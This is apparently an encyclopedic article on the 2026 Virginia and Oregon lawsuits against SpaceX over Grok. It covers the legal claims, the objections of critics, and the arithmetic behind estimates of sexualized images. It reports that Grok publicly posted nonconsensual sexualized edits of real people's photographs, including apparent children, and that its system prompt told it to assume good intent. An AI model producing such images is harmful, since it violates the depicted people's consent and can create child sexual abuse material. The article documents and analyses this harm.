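# Criticism of the Virginia and Oregon Grok lawsuits and SpaceX's response

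## The two lawsuits and the events behind them

On 23 November 2026, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and telecommunications company, over sexualized images of real people, some of them children, that users had made with the company's AI system, Grok. Jay Jones, the attorney general of Virginia, and Dan Rayfield, the attorney general of Oregon, each filed in a court of his own state. Both suits rely on state consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. They allege that SpaceX assured the public that Grok and the social network X were safe while it offered an image tool without adequate safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) still described the allegations as unresolved on 2 December.

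Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship, objects that the two states' lawsuits define harm too broadly and would make a platform liable for images its users create.

SpaceX owns X and Grok's developer, a unit called xAI until October 2026. On the day of the filings, SpaceX responded that Grok has safeguards, that abusers worked to get around them, and that it acts against those people (statement quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

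### Grok inside X

Grok is a chatbot that runs on a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to answer questions and follow instructions. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Musk launched it in 2023 and distributes it through X. People can also use it through a separate app and website. Oregon, citing SpaceX's filings, says that about 550 million people a month used X and Grok in the year to March 2026, and that about 117 million monthly users had tried Grok's AI features.

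Grok Imagine is Grok's tool for generating and editing images and video. A user types a prompt and can supply a picture for the tool to change. Its Spicy mode setting permitted sexualized output, but published accounts differ on what source images it could use. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025) described a feature that made nude videos from pictures created by Grok's own image generator, including pictures of celebrities and ordinary citizens. Silverman's summary of the Oregon case is similar. But according to a Reuters report, Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), both states allege that the mode lets users turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual or nude image or video.

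The accounts may describe the product at different dates. If the narrower description is right, many of the pictures that spread on X in the winter of 2025–26 would have come from the ordinary editing tool. Spicy mode would then be better evidence of how SpaceX marketed Grok than of how users made those pictures. In a post of 14 January 2026, which Popular AI reproduces, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only of imaginary adults.

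X put the editing tools directly into the social network in late 2025. If a woman posted an ordinary holiday photograph, a stranger could reply to it, tag the @grok account and ask for the same picture with her in a bikini. Grok would generate the altered version and post it publicly without her permission, on the same network where her friends had seen the original. The stranger needed no image-editing skill or other software.

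Court filings in a private case, reported by KQED, give real examples. A plaintiff identified as Ohio Doe posted a photograph on 1 January 2026, and she alleges that within two days Grok had made at least six altered versions and posted them publicly on X. A man identified as New Jersey Doe posted a shirtless photograph on 4 January and found two altered images the next day. Both reported the images to X.

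US law treats different kinds of such images differently. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and making, possessing or sharing it is a crime. Sexualized deepfakes of minors (realistic fakes that show real people) also count as CSAM and are illegal under federal law, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is a nude or sexually explicit image of a real person, authentic or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* lists both categories and adds "other non-consensual sexualized images". That phrase is broad enough to cover a picture of a real adult woman in underwear, and an objection that the states define harm too broadly is strongest for images of that kind.

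### From December 2025 to the filings

According to Virginia's complaint, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. X users soon discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok generated and posted in nine days, at least 41 percent of them sexualized images of women, a figure the North Carolina Department of Justice later quoted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated about three million sexualized images over eleven days. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, pointed to regulators already acting in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and urged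 American officials to open investigations. California opened one in January. Late that month, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to xAI, including those of Virginia and Oregon, according to the Illinois Attorney General. They asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing such images and remove the existing ones, and they wanted X users to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content. By then xAI had restricted image editing, and the North Carolina officials acknowledged that its measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images.

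SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. By November it faced more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals who said that Grok had generated sexual images of them as adults or as minors. According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action.

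Stanciuc and the Reuters report in Claims Journal both call the November cases the first that any US state had brought over Grok's images, and this appears to be right. Several other attorneys general had announced investigations.

The city of Baltimore sued over Grok on 24 March 2026, eight months before Virginia and Oregon did. Its complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), was filed in the Circuit Court for Baltimore City under the city's Consumer Protection Ordinance. It asked for civil penalties and an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Much like the two states, Baltimore argued that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people while Grok produced sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. Baltimore's lawyers called it the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes, so smaller cities may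 also have sued.

### What each state pleads

Virginia and Oregon named the same four defendants, which are Space Exploration Technologies Corp., SpaceX's full corporate name; X Corp., which runs the social network; and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which formerly used the xAI name. Baltimore apparently named the same companies under their older names. The November cases rest entirely on state law and are in state courts, as the legal journalist Chris Geidner noted on the day. Popular AI summarizes the claims in each complaint, which compare as follows.

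| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Statute | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Claims about statements | SpaceX misrepresented which safeguards it had and how well it enforced them | SpaceX gave misleading assurances about safety |
| Claims about silence | SpaceX intentionally concealed risks | SpaceX failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product |
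| Claim about the conduct itself | None separate from the deception claims | Offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable practice |

To win a misrepresentation claim, a state has to show what SpaceX promised the public and that Grok and X did not work as promised at the time. Oregon points to X's published policy of "zero tolerance" toward child sexual exploitation and to xAI's policies against the sexual exploitation of children, and it argues that consumers did not get the protection those policies led them to expect. When Jones announced Virginia's suit, he similarly said that X's users had relied on false reassurances that their data and images would be safe on the platform.

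The states allege that SpaceX knew of a danger and kept quiet about it, which can be concealment even if the company said nothing false. Virginia alleges that the companies hid the risks on purpose, so their knowledge and intentions are part of the case. Oregon treats Grok more as a faulty product and argues that its defects were serious enough that the companies should have told people about them when they delivered it.

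Oregon's additional claim does not depend on what SpaceX told anyone. An unconscionable practice is conduct toward consumers that a statute treats as grossly unfair, and Oregon applies the term to the decision to offer Grok in the state it was in. According to Silverman, the complaint lists protections that Oregon regards as standard in the industry and that it says Grok lacked:

- adequate red-teaming before release, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points;
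- filters on both the prompts and the finished images;
- evaluations by independent outsiders;
- effective monitoring of the methods that users developed to get past restrictions.

Rayfield's public account of the case relies on this claim. In the press release, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), he said SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". He also said the company treated the missing protections as a selling point and promoted them as Spicy mode.

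Virginia makes much the same allegations about the product. Jones alleges in his complaint that SpaceX removed industry-standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as quoted by OPB. If a judge found SpaceX's assurances too vague to mislead anybody, Oregon could still argue that releasing the tool was grossly unfair in itself, but Virginia would have to rely on its claims about what the companies concealed. Both states want penalties and court orders against SpaceX, and they have hired the same outside law firm.

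Consumer protection law fits some of the people in these pictures better than others. Jones said he sued on behalf of the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", and Popular AI summarizes the states' shared argument as a claim about what people could reasonably expect when they used Grok or posted photographs on X. Ohio Doe, who posted a picture of herself, matches that description, but nobody alleges that South Carolina Roe, another plaintiff in the same private case, used X. Roe learned in February 2026 that her father had been arrested on charges involving CSAM, and she alleges that he had used Grok to turn images of her as a minor into sexual ones, which he did not share on X. It is hard to see how an assurance to X's users could have deceived her.

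Private plaintiffs can try other claims. *Doe v. X.AI Corp.* is a proposed class action on behalf of everyone whom Grok depicted in a sexualized image without consent. The plaintiff alleges defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and misuse of her likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Those claims center on the people depicted, while the two states' claims center on consumers. Someone like Roe would therefore mainly be evidence in the states' cases of what Grok could do, and she would benefit chiefly if a court ordered SpaceX to change the product.

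## Which images the complaints count as harmful

In a Reclaim the Net article on 27 November 2026, Cindy Harper first objects to how the lawsuits define harm. She says Virginia and Oregon group plainly illegal material with a wider category that includes images of people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis or underwear".

The states call that wider category nonconsensual sexualized images. When the Virginia Attorney General announced the case, he described fabricated images of people who were nude, "partially nude" or engaged in sexual activity. "Partially nude" could describe a woman in a bikini or someone more exposed.

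### What the criminal law covers

Under federal law, an altered picture is CSAM if it makes an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, even if the original photograph was innocent. That conduct includes a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area, so a picture can qualify without showing a sexual act. Virginia's child pornography statute also covers altered images of a recognizable child. Oregon criminalizes making, sharing and possessing sexual images of children, and the federal law applies there too. Nobody in this dispute defends such images, and SpaceX calls them "abhorrent".

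How the law treats a picture of an adult depends largely on which parts of the body are visible. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated deepfakes, without consent (Mother Jones, *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon have similar criminal laws.

| | What the picture has to show | Main further conditions |
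|---|---|---|
| Federal law (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or sexual conduct | The person did not consent, and the publisher intended or caused harm; a fake has to look authentic to a reasonable viewer |
| Virginia | Nudity, or undress that exposes the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast | The sender acted maliciously, to coerce, harass or intimidate |
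| Oregon | Uncovered genitals, pubic area or female nipple, or sexual conduct | The sender meant to harass, humiliate or injure the person, and did so |

An altered picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini therefore usually doesn't violate any of the three criminal laws. A picture with a transparent bikini could violate them, and one with very skimpy swimwear is more likely to violate Virginia's law than federal law because Virginia's statute mentions buttocks. Harper is right that the states' definition includes many pictures that people can legally make and post.

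In early coverage, Gizmodo wrote that the images users were requesting seemed to violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is plausible for nude pictures but not for most bikini pictures. Mother Jones reported that Grok had posted that its actions might have broken the Act, but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of whether it broke the law. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images when people report them, but according to Gizmodo, that duty began only on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the surge of images on X.

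Pictures of children complicate Harper's objection. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, that X users asked Grok to alter real photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis and posing them sexually. A picture of a child in a bikini is not automatically CSAM, but it can be. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction over videos of girls in bikinis, leotards and underwear because the videos focused on their genital areas. If the states dropped everything except CSAM and intimate imagery, they would also drop sexualized pictures of clothed children that prosecutors might struggle to prosecute as CSAM.

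### Musk, the toaster and the muscles

Harper points to three pictures to show how broad the complaints are. One shows Musk in a bikini, and another a toaster in a bikini. The third comes from Virginia's testing, in which Grok gave a real person larger muscles and tighter clothing.

Musk consented to the picture of himself by asking for it, and the other picture shows a toaster, so neither can be an injury under the states' own definition. The pictures make more sense as evidence of how Musk promoted the tool and what he knew about it.

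Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* describes another case, in which the plaintiff says the surge in Grok's sexual images began in late December 2025, after Musk had asked the chatbot to depict him in a bikini. The states could use the same sequence to support Virginia's allegation that weak safeguards were a selling point. Proving that Musk's picture caused the surge would be harder, because Grok's editing tools had just become available to everyone.

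Musk posted the toaster in early January, when people were already objecting to Grok's edits to photographs of women and children, and wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" about it. The Free Press Journal reported that the post drew more than 8 million views within 24 hours, and that users then put bikinis on rockets, Cybertrucks and historical figures. Many users found this harmless and funny, while others said the trend enabled harassment. Gizmodo took the post as further evidence that Musk did not care. That is a guess based on a joke, and it would be weak evidence that SpaceX deliberately concealed a danger. The post may still help show that Musk knew about the bikini trend by then.

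The muscle picture is a better example for Harper because it shows a real person. Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI. Because the picture came from a test, it bears mainly on Virginia's claim that SpaceX misdescribed how well it enforced its safeguards. It is not very persuasive even on that claim, because clothing can be tight without revealing much. If Grok refused to undress the person and only made him or her more muscular, SpaceX could say its safeguard worked as intended. If Virginia does regard the picture as sexualized, its category of sexualized images extends well beyond bikinis, and its limits are hard to identify.

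### Consent and the use of a real photograph

The states can answer that Harper focuses on the garment, but the harm comes from what someone did with another person's photograph. A woman who posts her own beach photograph chooses the picture and who will see it, and she loses both choices if a stranger has Grok alter it. Jones accused xAI of letting Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit".

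The requests that Conger and colleagues described support this reply. Many users wanted to undress a particular woman, not to get a swimwear picture for its own sake, and a bikini was one way to do it. Private plaintiffs counted such pictures as a wrong before Virginia and Oregon did. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in January, objects to "sexualized or revealing deepfakes of women" and describes increasingly explicit prompts to undress women by placing them in bikinis.

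Some degrading images are not sexual. Ashley St. Clair, who has sued xAI, told Fortune (2026) that people were using Grok to make images of her being burned. A definition limited to sexualized images would exclude these, although an objection based on consent would cover them.

The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January also treated consent as more important than clothing when they asked for user control over Grok's edits. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists Utah, Idaho and Kansas among the signatories, along with New York and Oregon, so the idea had support from both parties. Such a setting would protect people in photographs from unwanted edits, whether those added muscles or a bikini, and nobody would have to decide which edits were sexual.

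Lack of consent is too broad a test for harm, however, because satirists routinely alter pictures of politicians without permission. The states therefore need the word "sexualized" to separate abuse from mockery, but it is the vaguest word in the definition. Whether a picture of someone in swimwear is sexual depends on the pose, the original photograph and sometimes what the user typed. xAI has also objected to the wording of a Minnesota law on such images.

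The states could answer much of Harper's objection by counting only edits made without permission that remove a recognizable person's clothing or put that person in a sexual pose. A stranger's request to put a clothed woman in a bikini would still count. Musk's picture of himself and the one of the toaster would not, and the muscle picture probably would not either.

### X's promise about revealing clothing

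X's promise to restrict bikini pictures gives Virginia another reason to include them. In January 2026, X's Safety account announced limits to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk's xAI* also quotes the Safety account as saying that X now geoblocked (blocked by location) images of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", which is almost the same wording as the states' definition.

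Virginia alleges that X's statements about these changes were "false, deceptive or misleading", according to OPB. This claim does not require a bikini picture to be illegal or harmful. A company that advertises a cereal as nut-free when it contains nuts deceives its customers, even though nuts are legal and most people can eat them. Similarly, if X told users that Grok would no longer put real people in bikinis and Grok kept doing it, X misled users who posted photographs because of that promise.

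The exact wording of X's statements will matter. Its promise about editing concerned the Grok account on X, while Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's standalone app and website. St. Clair said the same to Fortune in January. SpaceX could respond that the promise was true of the Grok account and never covered the app. Virginia would then have to show that ordinary users took it as a promise about Grok in general, or that the Grok account on X also kept making the images. Fortune reported that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had found Grok still generating sexualized images of people despite X's restrictions, which may help Virginia on the second point. The geoblocking statement is harder to use, because blocking by location leaves the images available in some places, and Virginia would have to show that users there could expect protection.

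Users made the pictures that caused the outcry in late December and early January, mostly before X promised anything about revealing clothing, so nobody who posted a photograph in December can have relied on that promise. For the earlier period, the states need other assurances, such as X's policy of zero tolerance toward child sexual exploitation. An altered picture of an adult in a bikini contradicts neither that policy nor Musk's claim, quoted in Mother Jones, that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal".

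SpaceX's statement on the day of the lawsuits was narrower than the January announcement. Silverman quotes the company as saying that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" have no place on X or in Grok, and that its protections are designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people. Most people would not call a bikini picture explicit. But SpaceX promised in January to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing, so it cannot easily argue that the states invented the category of harmful but non-explicit images.

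### The claims without the bikini pictures

Even if a judge agreed with Harper and ruled that an altered picture of a clothed adult is not a harm under either state's consumer protection law, most of each case would probably survive.

Virginia could still claim that SpaceX misrepresented its safeguards against CSAM and nude deepfakes. Its concealment claim also has support that does not depend on swimwear images. OPB reports that Virginia cites Grok's published system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. If consumers did not know about these instructions, the allegation is serious even if the case excludes every picture of an adult. SpaceX could reply that it did not hide the instructions, because it published them.

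Virginia's claim about the January announcement depends more on the bikini pictures. It could survive a ruling that the pictures are harmless, since a false statement about a lawful feature can still mislead people. But if a judge excluded the pictures from the case altogether, Virginia would have little evidence that the announcement was false.

Oregon's case depends less than Virginia's on which images count as harmful. Sexual images of children alone could support its claims about misleading assurances and undisclosed defects, as well as its argument that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation. Under that method, the penalty would not depend directly on how many images of each kind Grok made.

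An earlier ruling against TikTok suggests that Virginia's claims could at least survive an early motion to dismiss. Jones filed in the same Richmond court where his predecessor, Jason Miyares, sued TikTok under the same consumer protection statute. The Office of the Attorney General of Virginia reported in *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok’s Request to Dismiss Case* that the court let that suit proceed on all counts. The judge decided only that the state had alleged enough to continue, and a different judge could take a different view of Grok.

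Both states would find it harder to show how widespread the problem was without the bikini pictures. Virginia alleges that X "was flooded with sexualized content", mostly of women, and the published counts of that content include more than nude images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, included people in underwear and swimwear in its estimate of three million such images.

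## The estimate of three million sexualized images

Both complaints cite an estimate that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. The estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which the Center for Countering Digital Hate published on 22 January, just over a week after X announced its limits on revealing clothing. Reclaim the Net uses the group's current name, the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Nichols (2026) confirmed in late November, in *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight*, that the group had recently rebranded.

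The group has an interest in the outcome. Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) summarizes a press release in which the group appealed for support and pointed out that both attorneys general had cited its research. According to Conger and colleagues, X sued the group in 2023 for collecting data from the network, and a court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. None of this makes the estimate wrong, and the group published enough of its method for outsiders to redo the arithmetic.

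### How the group reached the figure

Grok made and posted about 4.6 million images on X from 29 December 2025 through 8 January 2026. The researchers studied a random sample of 20,000 of them.

An AI model then labeled the sample. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and reports that it assessed whether each image looked like a photograph, whether it was sexualized and how old the people in it appeared to be. An image counted as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed any of the following:

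- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation;
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing;
- sexual fluids.

To identify images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted process to pick out candidates, and reviewers then checked that the person in each was clearly under 18. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson for the group who called the whole sample "manually reviewed", but the study describes manual review only for the images of children.

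The model labeled 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, and 101 of the 20,000 were sexualized images of apparent children. To get from the sample to all of X, the group multiplied each share by the total number of images. Its published results imply a total of about 4.62 million, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X:

- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.98%, and 64.98% of 4.62 million is about 3,003,000;
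- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, and 0.505% of 4.62 million is about 23,300.

Over eleven days, the estimate averages about 190 sexualized images a minute, and one of an apparent child every 41 seconds. According to Red Hot Cyber, the group separately estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. By the same arithmetic, that figure is based on about 43 images in the sample.

### How much chance could have changed it

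A different random sample of 20,000 images would have given slightly different results. The usual measure of this variation is the 95 percent margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) for a share *p* in a sample of *n* images. The calculation with the group's numbers is as follows.

| | All sexualized images | Sexualized images of apparent children |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
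| Share of the sample | 64.98% | 0.505% |
| Margin of error on the share | ±0.66 percentage points | ±0.10 percentage points |
| Estimated total | 3.00 million | 23,300 |
| 95 percent range for the total | 2.97 to 3.03 million | 18,800 to 27,900 |

The margin of error for the three million estimate is only about 31,000 images, or 1 percent. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a margin of 19 percent either way, because it is based on only 101 images. If the reviewers had classified ten of those differently, the estimate would have changed by about 2,300.

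These ranges assume that the labels were right and that everyone agrees on what the labels mean. Both assumptions are shakier than the sampling.

### Errors in the labels

The group gives the labeling model's accuracy as an F1 score of 95 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of two measures, an average that stays low if either one is low. The two measures are precision, the share of images labeled sexualized that were sexualized, and recall, the share of sexualized images that the model found. An F1 score of 95 percent therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of the labels were correct.

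The true total equals the reported total multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both were 95 percent, the wrongly included images would balance the missed ones, and the estimate of three million would be correct. But a model that found every sexualized image and was right in only 90.5 percent of its positive labels would also score 95 percent, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If the model instead found only 90.5 percent of sexualized images but all its positive labels were right, the true total would be about 3.3 million. Labeling errors could therefore throw the estimate off by about 300,000 in either direction, roughly ten times the sampling margin, even if the model did as well on the sample as it had in testing.

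Human reviewers could remove adults whom the AI had mistaken for children, but couldn't add children it had missed. They also kept only people who were clearly under 18, which presumably left out many older teenagers. Both choices make the estimate of 23,000 images of children more likely to be too low than too high under the group's own definition. However, reviewers could judge only how old people looked, and Grok may have invented some of them entirely.

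### Swimwear and consent

The definition creates a larger uncertainty, which bears most directly on Harper's objection. The group did not publish separate totals for swimwear, nudity and sexual poses. Its examples are mostly severe, such as women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape, but an ordinary picture of a man in swimming trunks would also count. Excluding images that showed nothing worse than ordinary swimwear would lower the estimate by 300,000 if they made up a tenth of the three million, or by 1.5 million if they made up half.

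Consent is even harder to determine, because the researchers collected neither the prompts nor the original pictures. They say they did not assess how many images Grok made without the consent of the people shown. If one user asks Grok to invent a woman on a beach, a second changes the background of her own bikini photograph, and a third has Grok undress a colleague, the estimate includes all three results. Only the third clearly belongs to the states' category of nonconsensual sexualized images.

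Later accounts have left out this limit. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, described the estimate as about three million "non-consensual" images. Red Hot Cyber called the images "sexually explicit", which is also wrong for many pictures of people in swimwear.

Some evidence suggests that many of the edits were made without consent. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The words "her", "remove" and "bikini" were common in the requests for images. Bouchaud also found that only 6 percent of Grok's images showed a recognizable public figure, so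 most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

That is consistent with strangers altering women's photographs, but it doesn't give a percentage. The figures on replies cover all requests to Grok, including questions about the news, and the person who wrote a post isn't always the person in the picture.

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, tried to count nonconsensual images. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, it found roughly one a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed, and called that estimate conservative. The estimate of 190 sexualized images a minute is an average scaled up to all of Grok's posts on X, while Copyleaks described only the stream it watched that day, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many images were consensual.

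### Other counts from the same weeks

Conger and colleagues, whose count for The New York Times was at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, used a much larger set, 525,000 images that Grok had posted. One AI model detected women, another classified images as sexual or not, and the reporters then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a Google model to label 20,000 images and confirmed the main proportions on 100 of them.

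| | Dates of the images examined | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized photorealistic images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

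The results are closer than they look. Bouchaud reports that 81 percent of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, which works out at 43 percent of all Grok's images, close to the 41 percent that Conger and colleagues found. If women made up the same proportion of the campaign group's sexualized images, they would account for about 53 percent of everything Grok posted, or 2.4 million images. Excluding men would then explain about half the gap between 65 and 41 percent. The rest presumably comes from the different definitions and dates and the newspaper's decision to estimate conservatively.

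The totals are also consistent. Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, and the campaign group's 4.6 million covers those nine days and the two before them. That leaves at most about 200,000 images for 29 and 30 December, which is plausible because the newspaper found 311,762 in the nine days before the surge.

TechSpot (2026) reported a higher figure from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. In a later update, AI Forensics (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The rate of 190 images a minute therefore cannot be extrapolated over the months between January and the lawsuits. The estimates also leave out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

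Counts of children differ more. Bouchaud found that 2 percent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this includes fully clothed children and some 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample, compared with the campaign group's 0.5 percent. Applied to all 4.62 million images, Bouchaud's rate would give about 7,000 instead of 23,000.

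Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Bouchaud's 30 include only girls and young women in minimal attire, whereas the campaign group also counted boys and sexual poses. Bouchaud also gathered the images on 2 January, before most of the surge, and could not have collected any that X had already deleted. Bouchaud does not claim that the sample represents all of Grok's output, so 7,000 is a poor substitute for 23,000, but the difference does show how much an estimate based on a few dozen images can change. Bouchaud's examples also provide information about consent that the totals do not. Most involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, after which other users asked Grok for degrading or sexual versions.

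### What the estimate can prove in court

The study is good evidence of how many sexualized images Grok produced and how quickly. Even the most cautious of the broad counts is 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, so Virginia's allegation that such content "flooded" X does not depend on one campaign group's definition. At a trial, the states would probably need an expert to defend the method. SpaceX could question that expert about swimwear and the F1 score, but neither objection would reduce the total to a small number.

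It is also good evidence that Grok made sexualized images of apparent children. The 101 images are more useful here than the 23,000 because reviewers saw them and a court could examine how each one was judged. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the study period ended. Red Hot Cyber reported that some images remained available through direct links after the posts containing them were gone. Both states could compare those findings with X's zero-tolerance policy.

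The study is less useful for showing what the companies knew during the surge, because the group published it after X had restricted the tool. Bouchaud's figures came earlier. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) is dated 5 January, three days before X limited image generation to paying users.

The study's definition is much wider than the criminal laws on intimate images and CSAM, so neither three million nor 23,000 is a count of unlawful images. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so they were not trying to measure it. Reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation, would be a better guide to the amount of suspected CSAM.

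An early assessment by the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for British law enforcement, is another reason not to assume that all 23,000 images were criminal. The foundation found images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web that users had allegedly made with Grok. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported on 8 January that the foundation considered these images clearly illegal, but had found none from the Grok chatbot on X that it thought clearly broke the law. The foundation was applying British standards and had not necessarily seen most of what Grok posted, so its assessment doesn't show that X was free of CSAM.

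The estimate is also worldwide, with no separate figure for people in Virginia or Oregon, so a judge could not multiply three million by a state's penalty for each violation. SpaceX is much better placed to supply the missing facts, because people made these requests on its own network, often in public replies to the original photographs. If the cases reach discovery, the states could ask for the prompts, the source pictures and the users' locations, and count the nonconsensual edits directly.

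## Who answers for an image that a user requests

Harper's main objection in the Reclaim the Net article is that users are responsible for the images because they create and upload them. She compares suing the platform to blaming Adobe for what somebody made in Photoshop, and says a win for the states would set a new precedent.

A stronger version of the argument is that the user chooses the woman, decides to humiliate her and knows she has not agreed, while nobody at the company has heard of her. Image editors also have many lawful uses, and a company that had to answer for every abuse would probably restrict its tool for everybody. Jones, as quoted by Stanciuc, said Grok "permitted users to routinely create and circulate" the images, which fits Harper's argument because it describes users as the creators. Rayfield instead accused SpaceX of letting Grok and X "create, host, and share" dangerous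 content.

### One image, from request to reply

A South Carolina woman suing xAI says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January 2026. A day later she discovered that Grok had made a new picture of her from it and put that picture where anyone could see it, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. She reported the image to X.

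A user on X can ask Grok to edit a picture by tagging its account or pressing an "edit image" button. The request consists of a short instruction and the woman's own photograph. The City of Baltimore says in its complaint that Grok can return up to four pictures in roughly three to five seconds. xAI could already refuse at the request stage, by running the instruction through a filter that rejects requests for sexual content.

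A model then makes the picture. *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a class action on behalf of minors, describes the usual method, called diffusion, in which a model starts from visual static and refines it step by step into a coherent image. The user controls none of those steps. Grok may have worked differently, because the same complaint quotes xAI's description of its 2024 image model, Aurora, as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. With either method, the user supplies words and a photograph, and the model generates what appears where the clothes were. xAI could refuse again at this stage by having a classifier (an automated model that labels images) check the finished picture before anyone sees it.

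Next, the Grok account posts the picture as a public reply. The person who asked for it uploads nothing. X then stores the reply and shows it to other people, who may repost it.

| Stage | Who acts | Who knows what | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A user picks the photograph and types the instruction | The user knows the purpose, and usually that the woman has not agreed | The user, or xAI with a filter on prompts |
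| Generation | xAI runs the model that makes the picture | xAI's systems hold the photograph and the instruction, but probably no employee looks at them | xAI, through the model's training, its standing instructions or a filter on finished images |
| Posting | The company's Grok account publishes the reply | The user and anyone reading the thread can see it | xAI and X |
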